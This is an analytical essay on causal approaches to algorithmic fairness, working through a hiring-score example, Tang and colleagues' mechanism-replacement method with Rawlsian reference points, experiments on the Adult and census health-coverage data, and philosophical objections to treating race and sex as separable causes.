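X₂ = 50 + 3X₁ + U₂

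The analyst knows the correct form, so direct correction is appropriate here. The table compares the woman with a man who has the same background factors, again with the company's deduction removed.

| | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 5 | 7 |
| Corrected rating | 50 + 15 = 65 | 50 + 21 = 71 |
| Corrected score | 10 + 65 = 75 | 14 + 71 = 85 |

Her score is ten points lower than when the analyst corrected only the biases against women, but the man's score falls by 14 points, from 99 to 85, so the gap between them narrows. That gap matters more than either score if the company hires the highest scorers.

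Switching sex could not have revealed this fault, because the arrow X₁ → X₂ does not start at A. Switching a woman's sex along A → X₁ gives her two more years of experience, which raise her rating by ten points, but the result does not show that the right increase was six. If women and men had equal experience, switching sex would not change the input to X₁ → X₂. Supervisors would still give a man with nine years of experience eight undeserved points over a man with five, and no protected attribute distinguishes the two men.

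Tang and colleagues make the same point about height. Men are taller than women on average, which is not discriminatory. If a process favours tall people for no good reason, the fault is in the causal arrow that starts at height, and it harms a short man as much as a woman of the same height. They also mention discrimination based on accent, weight and family status, which can enter a process far from the usual protected attributes.

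A reference point would be a poor substitute for correcting the slope directly here. Suppose the analyst doesn't know the right slope and feeds five years of experience into the rating equation for everyone. Ratings then no longer reward experience at all, so the woman scores 85 and the man 89. This removes the two undeserved points per year, but also the three deserved ones. A reference point blocks an arrow's entire influence, so it works better when that influence should not exist than when it is too strong.

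Direct correction can repair a fault most precisely, but analysts can use it least often because it requires knowledge that the hiring records cannot provide. The records show that supervisors add five points a year, but analysts need another source for the figure of three, such as a study of how the quality of people's work changes with experience. Tang and colleagues accept that analysts often lack this knowledge, and they offer no method for obtaining it.

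When an influence should not exist, marking its arrow as objectionable can avoid the recanting witness problem. Suppose again that supervisors should ignore experience, but the company may count it in the score. The data cannot isolate the effect of sex along A → X₁ → X₂ → S. The analyst can instead mark X₁ → X₂ as objectionable, using each person's actual experience in the score equation and a fixed value in the rating equation. This gives the scores everyone would receive if supervisors ignored experience, which is a different quantity from the effect of sex along that path.

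### Errors in the model

Fairness constraints can't distort the neutral arrows if the model is trained without them, but the fitted mechanisms can still be wrong for other reasons. In the mentoring example, the regression estimated the supervisors' bias at six points instead of ten, so feeding 0 into the two arrows from sex gives the woman 81 instead of 85.

Tang and colleagues say an advantage of their method is that it does not depend on whether the data can identify a causal effect. This is true in that the algorithms always produce a number, because they only feed values into fitted functions. But we can interpret 85 as the score she would have received in a company without bias only if the mechanisms are correct, and the data cannot guarantee that.

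The graph may also be wrong. *Causal Humility* (2026) ran three procedures for learning causal graphs on the same features of the Adult dataset. A pathway that matters for fairness could appear under one procedure and be absent or unresolved under another, and an analyst cannot mark an arrow as objectionable if the graph does not contain it.

Tang and colleagues limit their method to systems without feedback, where modularity holds. If low ratings discouraged people and worsened their later work, repairing the ratings would also change how people work. There is a separate dispute about whether modularity holds for race and sex at all.

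### How new the approach is

Without direct correction, Tang and colleagues grant, their rule is technically "the edge-specific version of causal intervention", which Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen had already described. The hiring example confirms this, since path-specific fairness also gave the woman 85. When every objectionable arrow starts at sex and the reference point is the other sex, intervening on variables and intervening on mechanisms give the same result. Direct correction is different, but it is a soft intervention, which causal modellers also already knew about.

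They were also not the first to train without fairness constraints and neutralise an input afterwards. They acknowledge that Chiappa and Gillam's method also begins with unconstrained training, and the charge of disguised procedural unfairness is much weaker against that method than against methods that constrain coefficients. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, had already proposed a way to remove proxy effects that keeps more predictive accuracy than banning the contentious variables.

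Insurance has a particularly clear precedent. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) sets out a pricing rule introduced by Lindholm and colleagues:

price(x) = Σ_d μ(x, d) P*(d)

μ(x, d) is the expected loss for a customer with ordinary features x and protected attribute d, estimated from all the data. P* is a distribution of the attribute that is the same for every customer, usually its distribution in the population. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) explains that a price that leaves the attribute out still depends implicitly on how likely each value of the attribute is, given the customer's other features. This is what happened when the rating's weight rose to 1.2.

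If half the applicants are women, applying the rule to the hiring score gives 2X₁ + X₂ − 3. The woman and a man with the same file both get 72. The rule changes only the last equation, so it neutralises A → S but leaves the supervisors' bias in the rating. Tang and colleagues' procedure also corrects the features that feed into the prediction.

US legal scholarship has similar proposals. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) argue that excluding every input correlated with race is impractical because nearly all inputs are. They propose two statistical methods that remove both the direct effect of race on predictions and its effect through proxies. In tests on New York City's pretrial system, both methods led to substantially fewer Black defendants being detained than commonly used algorithms did.

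The closest precedent is *DECAF* (van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues, 2021), a program for generating synthetic data. It trains a separate neural network for each variable in a causal graph, with no fairness constraint. To generate new records, it replaces the input on each biased arrow with a substitute value and then generates everything downstream. Other mechanisms stay unchanged, and users can change which arrows count as biased without retraining. Tang and colleagues leave DECAF out of their comparison with earlier methods, although their own method uses most of the same machinery.

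DECAF can also cut arrows that do not start at the protected attribute. To achieve demographic parity, it removes the arrow to the outcome from every direct cause that is associated with the attribute. On the Adult dataset, this reduced the difference between women's and men's rates of favourable predictions from 0.198 to 0.001. It also made the predictions less accurate, as the probability of ranking a random high earner above a random low earner fell from 0.781 to 0.672.

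The remaining difference is how the arrows are chosen. Van Breugel and colleagues' rules for cutting an arrow all depend on some relation to the protected attribute, although their software could cut any arrow. If women and men had equal experience, those rules would leave the supervisors' excessive reward for experience in place. Tang and colleagues let the analyst object to any mechanism, whether or not it is related to a protected attribute.

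Tang and colleagues also have a different aim from most work on path-specific fairness, which measures how much of an attribute's effect is unfair and then limits it. They build the prediction from the mechanisms that the analyst accepts, without measuring the effect of sex, and so deny that their framework is a special case or an extension of earlier causal definitions. They are right that their purpose is different, but their calculation is still a special case or an extension of those definitions, at least when every objectionable arrow starts at sex.

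The analyst has more to decide when the method also covers arrows that don't start at a protected attribute. An analyst with a list of protected attributes knows to look at the arrows that start at sex, but the list doesn't cover the arrow from experience to ratings. Ten disputed arrows can be labelled objectionable or not in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways, and each may give the applicant a different score. Tang and colleagues accept that their framework may not be effective when there is little guidance about which components are objectionable.

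## Choosing the value a disputed mechanism receives

After marking an arrow as objectionable, an analyst still has to choose its reference point, the fixed value that the arrow carries for everyone. In the original hiring model, this choice doesn't affect how the applicants rank. An applicant's score is 2X₁ + X₂ if the company feeds "man" into A → S and 2X₁ + X₂ − 6 if it feeds in "woman", so changing the reference point shifts every score by the same six points.

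The order can change in the version of the score where the company also takes a point off women for every year of experience:

S = 2X₁ + X₂ − 6A − A·X₁

Treating everyone as a man (A = 0) now gives 2X₁ + X₂, while treating everyone as a woman (A = 1) gives X₁ + X₂ − 6. The table compares two candidates using their recorded ratings.

| Candidate | Experience | Rating | Score with A = 0 | Score with A = 1 |
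|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 60 | 80 | 64 |
| Second | 5 | 67 | 77 | 66 |

Neither formula depends on the applicant's sex, so both remove the company's direct discrimination. But the first candidate gets the job under one formula and the second under the other. The insurance rule, which averages over the sexes, gives a third formula, which is 1.5X₁ + X₂ − 3 if half the applicants are women. The first candidate then wins by 72 to 71.5. If women make up more than 60 per cent of applicants, the second candidate wins.

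### Maximising the benefit of the least advantaged

Tang and colleagues take their answer from Rawls's difference principle, which requires that social and economic inequalities work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society. The analyst first specifies who the least advantaged people are, and then looks for the reference points that give them the highest average prediction:

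r* = argmax over r of E[Ŷ(r) | least advantaged]

Here r assigns one value to each objectionable arrow, and Ŷ(r) is the resulting prediction. Each value must be one that the variable at the start of the arrow can take. The formula assumes that a higher prediction is better for the person.

If women are the least advantaged group in the hiring example, the formula selects A = 0, because 2X₁ + X₂ is higher than X₁ + X₂ − 6 for every applicant. In a larger model, the best value for one arrow can depend on the values for the others, so the analyst has to search over combinations, of which there are about 9.8 million for ten arrows with five possible values each.

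Tang and colleagues use simulated annealing, a search method that makes random changes to a combination and keeps those that improve it. The method also accepts some changes that make the combination worse, but less often as it runs, which helps it avoid settling early on a mediocre combination. It may still miss the best one.

Maximising a group's predictions can also fail to benefit the group. Suppose the first candidate in the table is a man, the second is a woman, and there is one job. The formula selects A = 0 because that gives her 77 points instead of 66, but the man then scores 80 and gets the job. With A = 1 she would have scored lower but been hired. The formula suits a lender who approves everyone above a fixed cut-off better than an employer with a limited number of places.

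### How far the difference principle applies

Tang and colleagues describe automated decision-making as "a microcosm of social institutions", but acknowledge that Rawls was concerned mainly with the structure of the institutions themselves. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) argues that principles for the basic structure of society were not designed to govern individual actions, so it is an open question whether and when they can justify a fairness metric. An employer choosing reference points can compare only its own applicants, and the least advantaged members of society may not be among them.

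According to *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023), Rawls's difference principle concerns the absolute welfare of the worst off, not gaps between groups. Reference points that raise men's predictions as much as women's are therefore consistent with the principle. The paper also says that his principle of fair equality of opportunity is mostly about what a society provides so that people can live healthy, fulfilling lives, and that he did not mean it to govern every algorithmic decision.

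*Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) criticises earlier attempts to apply Rawls for using the difference principle on its own. Rawls gave priority to equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and he measured advantage in primary goods, such as rights and income. Tang and colleagues do include fair equality of opportunity, which they use to protect the neutral arrows. But they measure advantage by the prediction, and a higher prediction isn't always good for the person. Silva pointed out that an optimistic forecast in a loan decision can leave the borrower in debt.

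The method also fits awkwardly with pure procedural justice. Tang and colleagues object that earlier work judges fairness by outcomes, yet they choose reference points by comparing the predictions each would produce. This is compatible with pure procedural justice, since Rawls similarly compares sets of rules by the prospects they offer people and then accepts whatever results when people follow the rules. But the method differs less from outcome-based methods than the paper suggests.

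*What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) classifies the difference principle as an ideal principle, one that describes how a perfectly just world operates. People taking a nonideal approach start from existing injustices, examine the mechanisms that cause them, and ask who should change those mechanisms. The method combines the two, because marking an arrow as objectionable is a nonideal step that identifies something that went wrong, but an ideal principle then determines the replacement value.

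### Who loses under every model

Tang and colleagues returned to their simulated five-variable example to show that earlier methods neglect the least advantaged. They compared an ordinary regression with the example's three constrained models. Each model approved everyone whose prediction was above a threshold, and a higher threshold represented scarcer resources. The disadvantaged group made up 40 per cent of the population.

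- At a threshold of 0.6, the people whom all four models rejected comprised 29.3 per cent of the population from the disadvantaged group and 37.5 per cent from the other group. The disadvantaged group therefore made up 43.9 per cent of these rejections.
- At a threshold of 0.3, the people whom all four models accepted comprised 27.2 per cent of the population from the disadvantaged group and 54.5 per cent from the other group. The disadvantaged group made up 33.3 per cent of these acceptances.

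The gap looks larger within each group. At the lower threshold, all four models accepted 68 per cent of disadvantaged people and 91 per cent of the others.

Tang and colleagues conclude that these models don't arrange inequality to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, but a gap between groups can't establish that by itself. The simulation contains a neutral path from the protected attribute to the outcome, which can produce a gap, as the difference in experience does in the hiring example. The researchers would need to show that other reference points would have left the disadvantaged group better off, and they did not include their own method in this comparison.

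### Predicting income

The main test on real data uses the Adult dataset to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Tang and colleagues trained the modules on 32,561 records and tested them on 16,281. The model includes sex, age, native country, marital status, education, work and income, but omits race, capital gains and capital losses. They treated women as the least advantaged group and counted a prediction of more than $50,000 as an approval.

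They tried four sets of objectionable arrows, adding one arrow each time. The table shows the reference points the search selected, in the same order as the arrows, and the change in approval rates, in percentage points, compared with an ordinary model. Low earners are people whose recorded income is $50,000 or less.

| Objectionable arrows | Reference points | Women, low earners | Men, low earners | Women, high earners | Men, high earners |
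|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex → income | male | +0.6 | +0.1 | +2.9 | 0 |
| Also marital status → income | female, married | +38.7 | +32.3 | +44.9 | +26.9 |
| Also marital status → work | female, married, married | +39.1 | +32.8 | +44.2 | +27.1 |
| Also marital status → education | male, married, married, single | +48.3 | +46.3 | +42.6 | +29.8 |

Treating everyone as male on the arrow from sex to income made little difference. The large increases came only after the model also treated everyone as married.

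In the second and third rows, the search selected "female" for the arrow from sex to income. Tang and colleagues take this as evidence that helping women does not always mean treating them as men. The likely reason is an interaction like the one in the hiring score. Once everyone counts as married, the fitted model apparently predicts higher incomes for women than for men with the same other characteristics. This may be weak evidence of how employers would behave without discrimination. The dataset includes only people who worked, for example, and the married women among them may differ from other married women.

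The choice also changes with which other arrows are considered objectionable. In the last row, where the arrow from marital status to education is objectionable too, the search selected "male" again. An analyst deciding how to treat sex when predicting income would therefore first have to decide whether it is acceptable for marital status to influence education.

The increases among low earners are a more serious problem. Approving a low earner is a mistake in this task, and in the last row the rate of such mistakes rose by 48.3 points among women and 46.3 among men. The approval rate for high-earning men rose by only 29.8 points, so the gap in approval rates between high-earning and low-earning men shrank by 16.5 points. Among women, it shrank by 5.7 points. The formula doesn't penalise this, because it counts an approval as equally valuable whatever the woman earns. Tang and colleagues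 give no accuracy figures for this experiment.

The recorded incomes may reflect discrimination. Some women who earned less than $50,000 might have earned more if employers had treated them fairly, so approving them may not be a mistake. This could justify some of the increase among women, but it doesn't explain the similar increase among low-earning men well. Many of those men probably gained because the model treated them as married.

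Tang and colleagues also compared their method with Chiappa and Gillam's, which corrects a person's record for unfair effects of sex. Chiappa and Gillam's method lowered approval rates, including the already very low rates of low-earning women. However, comparing approval rates favours Tang and colleagues' method, which was designed to maximise them, and a lower rate among low earners means fewer mistakes. The two methods also correct for different things. Chiappa and Gillam object to marital status only to the extent that sex influences it, whereas a reference point on the arrow from marital status to income removes that arrow's influence for single and married men too.

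### Health coverage in three states

In another experiment, Tang and colleagues used 2021 US census survey data from Folktables, a collection of prediction tasks. The task was to predict which people under 65 with an annual income of no more than $30,000 have public health coverage. There were about 133,000 records from California, 67,000 from Florida and 64,000 from New York. The least advantaged group consisted of people with a disability or with difficulty seeing, hearing or thinking. The selected values differed between states, although the causal graph and the nine objectionable arrows were the same.

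| Objectionable arrow | California | Florida | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex → income | male | female | male |
| Race → income | some other race | white | white |
| Marital status → income | married | separated | divorced |
| Marital status → schooling | never married or under 15 | separated | married |
| Schooling → coverage | grade 5 | grade 7 | grade 5 |
| Disability → employment | with | with | without |
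| Vision difficulty → employment | without | with | with |
| Hearing difficulty → employment | without | without | without |
| Cognitive difficulty → employment | with | with | with |

The three states agree on only two of the nine arrows. Tang and colleagues note that states may need different values to satisfy the same requirements, but they don't explain why the best value for marital status would be "separated" in Florida and "divorced" in New York. Local rules on coverage might be one reason. Or several values might give almost the same average prediction, so small differences in the data or the search determine which one ranks best. The paper reports one value per arrow and doesn't show how much worse the alternatives would be.

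Tang and colleagues infer from the two rows where the states agree that the process discriminates more severely against people with hearing difficulties than against people with cognitive difficulties. The opposite is also possible, because public coverage often goes to people with little income or no work, so a value that makes employment less likely may make coverage more likely. If the model selects "with cognitive difficulty" for that reason, the difficulty must be a serious obstacle to getting a job.

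Some of the selected values do not seem neutral. On the arrow from schooling to coverage, the method treats a college graduate in California as someone who stopped at grade 5, presumably because the model associates little schooling with public coverage. In New York, the employment module's input describes someone with vision and cognitive difficulties but no disability. Few real records, if any, would combine these, so the module's prediction has little basis.

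These results also depend on one of the 2⁹, or 512, ways to label the nine arrows as objectionable or neutral. Tang and colleagues say they tested only a few sets on the Adult data because this number grows so fast. If each objectionable arrow can take either of two reference points, there are 3⁹, or 19,683, possible versions of the process.

### Whether the most favourable value is neutral

Tang and colleagues ask what would have happened if the objectionable part of the process "were ineffective". Replacing the input to a causal arrow with any constant makes the arrow ineffective, because the result no longer varies with the actual input. The question therefore does not determine which constant to use, and the difference principle selects the most favourable one.

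In the promotion example, the company promotes 70 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women because managers add eight points to men's ratings. If everyone gets the eight points, the promotion rate for both groups is 70 per cent. If nobody gets them, it is 50 per cent, and if everyone gets four points, it is 60 per cent.

The difference principle selects 70 per cent. This is the correct repair if managers rate men accurately and underrate women, but not if they rate women accurately and overrate men. The company could investigate by asking managers to rate a sample of work without knowing who did it. Maximising women's predictions cannot replace that evidence, because it would give 70 per cent in both cases.

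The difficulty is greater when the disputed input has a wide range. Suppose supervisors should ignore experience, and the most experienced applicant has eight years. To maximise predictions, the company would enter eight years into the rating equation for everyone. With the biases against women also removed, the woman in the hiring example would score 100, compared with 85 using five years, and every other applicant would also gain 15 points. This wouldn't change who is hired if the company picks the highest scorers, but with a fixed cut-off it would hire more people without any evidence that they do better work.

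Tang and colleagues say that an analyst can also choose reference points to benefit one specific individual. The formula then finds the most favourable prediction that the disputed arrows allow for that person.

When there is no evidence of how a neutral mechanism would have behaved, favouring the people the process harmed is a reasonable way to choose the reference points, and publishing those points would let others object to them. But the resulting score reflects a decision about who should benefit, and the company shouldn't present it as the score a fair process would have produced.

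### Later work

No published work appears to critique this method directly, but some work is relevant to the choice of reference points. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that relying on algorithms is procedurally unjust where structural injustice already exists. They say that algorithms on their own lack a sufficiently nuanced model of which cases are relevantly similar. This is a reason to doubt that an optimiser should decide, for example, to count both a widow and a never-married man as married.

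*Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines procedural fairness as using the same decision logic for different people or groups. The paper tests for this by comparing how much each feature contributes to the predictions for similar people from two groups. The hiring score with the extra deduction would fail, because a year of experience adds two points for a man and one for a woman. Both replacement formulas would pass because they use the same weights for everyone, so this definition can't determine which of the two candidates should get the job.

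The closest later development, which shares several authors with the original method, is *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025). In it, Tang, London and colleagues argue that researchers should study conditions such as school funding or access to health care. They say that an arrow from race to education may stand for the effects of neighbourhoods and institutions, but changing the value of race doesn't change those conditions. They don't direct this point at the earlier method, but it applies to the health coverage experiment, where feeding "white" into the arrow from race to income in New York doesn't specify which schools, neighbourhoods or employers would have been different.

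Their data also show that a single value for race or sex can hide large economic differences. Among African American women in California, median annual income was $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. Treating everyone in a protected group as equally disadvantaged can therefore misdirect help. In their mathematical model of college admissions, a quota for minority applicants can hold non-minority applicants from a poor region to a higher standard than minority applicants from a rich one.

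In a study of breast cancer screening, Tang, London and colleagues replaced a mechanism with one that already operates elsewhere. They used about 54,000 mammography records from a US health system that applies the same screening guideline everywhere. On average, white women in poor areas had their first screening more than three years later than white women in rich areas. The researchers then simulated 10,000 screenings in a poor region. Of these, 1,367 led to early detection under the region's existing pattern of first-screening ages, compared with 1,461 under the rich region's pattern. They caution that the simulation leaves out other influences on cancer and does not support causal claims about the barriers to screening. Still, the replacement pattern is easier to defend than a value selected because it produces the highest predictions, since people in another region already follow it.

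## The objection that race and sex cannot be separated from their effects

Every counterfactual so far has changed one part of a causal model and left the rest unchanged. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that race and sex cannot be changed this way. Their argument has four steps.

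1. An analyst must be able to change one variable in a causal model without thereby changing any other. Other variables may respond, but only as effects.
2. Race and sex are social statuses, not just bodily traits. Much of what causal models show as the effects of a status, such as which subjects women tend to study, is part of what the status is.
3. Nobody can change a status separately from the things that make it up. It therefore makes no sense to change sex alone, or to change its supposed effects and assume that sex stays the same.
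4. A causal model therefore cannot measure how far race or sex alone was responsible for a decision.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) defends causal models by describing race at two levels of detail, but it first explains the objection with an example about colour. An experimenter trains a bird to peck at anything red. The experimenter can paint an object blue or bribe the bird not to peck, and neither action is a way of doing the other, so colour and pecking are separate variables. A model with an arrow from an object's colour to its shade would treat being red as a cause of being crimson. But nobody could turn the object from red to blue and then observe the effect on its shade, because making it blue means giving it a shade of blue.

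A relation is constitutive when one thing is part of what another is, as with colour and shade. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that causes come before their effects, as when a rock breaks a window, whereas constitutive relations hold at a single moment. August is part of summer in the northern hemisphere, so it does not cause summer.

### What a social category consists of

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann begin with religion. Suppose a causal model includes a variable for being Catholic and others for believing in the resurrection, accepting the Pope's authority and attending Sunday Mass. It is unclear which way the arrows should point, since these beliefs and practices are much of what being Catholic means.

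Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that individuals can depart from the pattern, as in their example of Clara, a Catholic who rejects the Pope and has not been to Mass since she was six. But their claim is about the category. Suppose all Catholics gave up Sunday Mass and went to a Saturday service at a Jewish temple. Under a modular model, the meaning of "Catholic" and all its other effects would stay the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the category would have become something else.

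Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about the Berkeley admissions data. The usual graph has one arrow from sex to department and another from sex to admission, so an analyst can imagine women and men applying to mathematics at equal rates while admissions staff respond to an applicant's sex exactly as they do now. But people associate mathematics with men partly because more men apply. They argue that this association is part of what sex means in our society, so equal application rates would change what the admissions staff are responding to.

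Proponents of this objection argue that race and sex must be more than bodily traits, using the example of an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it is not wrong in the particular way sex discrimination is, because attached earlobes have no social significance. If society treated people with attached earlobes as unsuited to mathematics and steered them away from it, rejecting them would become discrimination of the familiar kind. On this view, the "direct effect" of sex on admission is objectionable only because of a wider social pattern, which causal models represent with separate arrows.

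The example shows that the wrong depends on the wider pattern, but not that the pattern is part of the attribute. Similarly, an insult hurts only people who understand the language, but the insult and their understanding of it are separate, and either could change without the other.

### What a changed name shows

Some influential experiments on discrimination seem to separate race from its effects, which the objectors call impossible. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent fictitious résumés to employers who had advertised jobs in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They randomly assigned each résumé a white-sounding or African-American-sounding name, so the two groups of applicants were equally qualified on average.

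NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names* reports that résumés with white names received 50 per cent more callbacks for interviews than those with African-American names. Applicants with white names had to send about ten résumés to get one callback, and those with African-American names about 15. A white name increased callbacks as much as eight more years of experience did. The gap was similar across occupations and industries. Federal contractors and self-described equal opportunity employers discriminated as much as others. Bertrand and Mullainathan, who ran the study, found little evidence that employers were reacting to the social class that a name suggests.

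The usual interpretation is that the gap measures the effect of race, because the name was the only systematic difference. Kohler-Hausmann agrees that such studies reveal discrimination but denies that they isolate race, because the same credential has a different meaning for a Black applicant than for a white one. Suppose a researcher lists a high school diploma for both applicants to make them look equally educated. Because of segregation and the neglect of Black schools, an employer may assume that the Black applicant went to a worse school. If both diplomas come from a well-known, mostly white school, the employer may suspect that the Black applicant benefited from affirmative action.

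Kohler-Hausmann thinks that if a researcher cancelled every such assumption, only skin colour or a name without social meaning would remain, and an employer who disliked either would be like one who disliked freckles. She compares the search for the effect of race alone to asking how being "Germany" rather than "Uruguay" affects a country once we remove its history, language and institutions. In her view, an audit study is convincing because most people believe that Black and white applicants with these credentials deserve the same response.

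One of Bertrand and Mullainathan's results supports her point about credentials. A better résumé increased callbacks more for white names than for African-American ones, so employers did not give the same qualifications the same weight. The names still caused the gap, whatever employers inferred from them, because the researchers assigned names at random. The remaining dispute is whether to call this an effect of race, of employers' perception of race, or of a signal of race.

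The choice of description matters more when a study finds no gap. Mossé and colleagues imagine an in-person study in which a male and a female actor both attend interviews in a skirt and makeup. They are dressed alike, but only the man breaks a social norm. If the employer treats them equally, that does not show how the employer would treat a man in a suit and a woman in a skirt. Someone has to decide which comparison is relevant to fairness, because random assignment does not determine it.

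Courts also have to choose what an analysis should control for. In *United States v. Johnson* (2015), the federal government accused a North Carolina sheriff's office of targeting Latino drivers, and its expert analysed 20,059 records of traffic stops. Kohler-Hausmann reports that the judge rejected this evidence partly because the analysis did not control for factors such as the severity of a driver's conduct. But officers assess conduct after seeing the driver, so their assessments may be biased. Kohler-Hausmann argues that choosing what to control for means deciding what may fairly count. She is right, although causal modellers would also warn against controlling for something that a driver's perceived ethnicity may have influenced.

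### Which counterpart and which theory of race

Path-specific fairness tries to take account of the wider effects of race, but Hu doubts that it can find the right person to compare with. In *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019), an essay published by Phenomenal World, she imagines Jamal, a Black student with a grade-point average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school. His white counterpart, Greg, could be any of three people:

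- a student at the same school with the same average of 3.7
- a student at the same school with an average of 3.9, if we add the gap between Black and white students there
- a student at a mostly white school nearby with an average of 3.82, if we use the national gap.

All these gaps are facts about the world, so the facts alone do not determine which Greg to use. A complete causal model would identify one of them, because its equations specify whether race influences which school a student attends and how much it influences grades. Hu then asks how to choose between models, and she thinks the choice depends mostly on moral judgements. We keep a model's list of unfair paths if the model gives a result we consider fair, and revise the list otherwise. She therefore asks what the causal reasoning adds.

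A causal model shows consequences that we could not have seen in advance. In the hiring example, someone might object to the supervisors' bias and the company's deduction without knowing that removing them raises the woman's score from 69 to 85. People test most moral principles by looking at their consequences and then revising the principles, so the circularity Hu describes is not a fault specific to causal models.

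In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that switching someone's race also presupposes a theory of what race is, and they consider three such theories.

- **Essentialism** treats race as a biological category that people inherit. An analyst could switch it like any other trait, but science has discredited the theory.
- **Scepticism** holds that races do not exist, which leaves nothing to switch.
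- **Constructivism** holds that history and power created racial categories, which people should keep using in order to fight racial injustice.

Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that constructivists can treat race as a variable to switch outside the fight against racial injustice, so they conclude that counterfactual fairness may depend on essentialism. But constructivists can say that the categories could have been different and still ask how a person would have fared in another existing category. Looking for discrimination in hiring or lending is also part of the fight against racial injustice. Kasirzadeh and Smart also say that the definition keeps everything else about a person the same, but this describes the test that flips one column of the data. Counterfactual fairness lets every variable that descends from race in the causal model change.

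On a well-known philosophical account, a counterfactual is true if its consequence holds in the worlds most similar to ours where its condition is met. Consider the claim that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. A world in which he presses it and nothing happens resembles ours much more than a world destroyed by war, so judging by simple resemblance wrongly makes the claim false. The philosopher David Lewis proposed ranked criteria for similarity, the first of which is to avoid large violations of the laws of nature. Kasirzadeh and Smart see no obvious way to apply such criteria to social categories such as race and sex.

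A structural causal model uses equations instead of a ranking of possible worlds, but someone still has to choose the variables and arrows. Kasirzadeh and Smart therefore want developers to state which theory of race they have adopted, whom they consulted about it, what is lost by turning race into a variable, and whether their choice could cause harm. Developers could answer these questions and still use counterfactual fairness.

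### Whether race has uniform effects

Tolbert, in *Causal Agnosticism About Race* (2024), draws the weaker conclusion that we can reasonably withhold judgement about whether race is a cause. Researchers can infer that something is a cause only if certain conditions hold, and Tolbert doubts that they hold for race.

One of these conditions is positivity, which requires the data to contain people of each race at every level of the other relevant variables. If every white applicant in a dataset went to one school and every Black applicant to another, no statistical method could separate the effect of race from the effect of the school. Race and socioeconomic status are so closely related in the United States that, in some comparisons, one group may contain few real people. Researchers can send out résumés with any combination of name and credentials, but Mossé and colleagues note that the combination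 may represent a small and atypical group, or nobody at all.

Tolbert also doubts that the effects of race are uniform enough for race to explain outcomes. An experimenter could change the race a résumé suggests by replacing "Greg" with "Jamal", or Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university. These changes might affect callbacks by different amounts, in which case "the effect of race" would not be a single number.

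Both doubts are partly about evidence. With better data, researchers could find more comparable people, and they can test whether different signs of race have similar effects. The objection that race cannot be separated from its parts would remain even with unlimited data.

### Two senses of modularity

Mossé and colleagues point out that researchers use the word "modularity" for two different requirements.

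- **Separate variables:** an analyst can change one variable without thereby changing another. Colour and shade fail this requirement.
- **Independent mechanisms:** the way a variable responds to its causes does not depend on how other variables are distributed in the population.

The hiring example can meet the first requirement and fail the second. Suppose women in the field have two years less experience than men on average, and supervisors therefore mark women down five points for each year of the gap. The deduction is ten points, as before.

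If we switch one woman's sex, the average gap hardly changes and the rating equation still holds. But suppose we remove the cause of the gap for everyone, so that the equation for experience becomes X₁ = 6 + U₁. The woman with U₁ = 1 now has seven years of experience, and the unchanged rating equation gives her 50 + 35 − 10 = 75. But her rating would be 85, because the gap has closed and supervisors no longer have a reason to mark women down.

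In this example, the average gap causes the supervisors' bias, and a larger model could include the gap as a variable, so nothing here is constitutive. Part of the argument about Berkeley works the same way. If more women applied to mathematics, people's views of women and mathematics would probably change, but that could be an ordinary effect. Kohler-Hausmann raises a similar doubt about health research, asking why race would have the same relationship to health if Black and white families lived in equally prosperous neighbourhoods.

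The table shows how far each kind of intervention depends on the two requirements.

| Intervention | Separate variables | Independent mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Switching one person's sex everywhere | needed only to call the resulting changes effects | hardly needed |
| Switching one person's sex along some arrows | needed | hardly needed |
| Switching everyone's sex | needed only to call the resulting changes effects | needed |
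| Changing one mechanism for everyone | needed | needed |

The full switch depends less on treating sex and its effects as separate variables, because it changes sex and all its descendants together. The woman in the hiring example scores 99 as a man whether her two missing years of experience are an effect of being a woman or part of it. Similarly, we can turn a red object blue without deciding whether its shade is separate from its color. We would still need to pick a shade of blue, and in the full switch the equations determine the corresponding details. Path-specific fairness is more exposed to the objection, because it gives someone a man's ratings and a woman's experience, which makes sense only if one can change without the other.

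Changing mechanisms does not avoid the objection. Tang and colleagues assume that changing one local causal module leaves the mechanisms in all the others unaffected, and they equate this modularity with the independence of mechanisms. Their method has an advantage when an analyst directly corrects a mechanism, such as supervisors marking women down, because it does not change anyone's sex. But the analyst must still separate the supervisors' treatment of women from everything else that being a woman involves. The modularity assumption might also fail, because if every supervisor in the country stopped marking women down, other people might treat women differently too.

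Treating the other mechanisms as fixed is reasonable when the repair is small. If one company removes a six-point deduction from its own formula, the effect on the rest of society will be slight. The assumption becomes less plausible as more employers make the same change.

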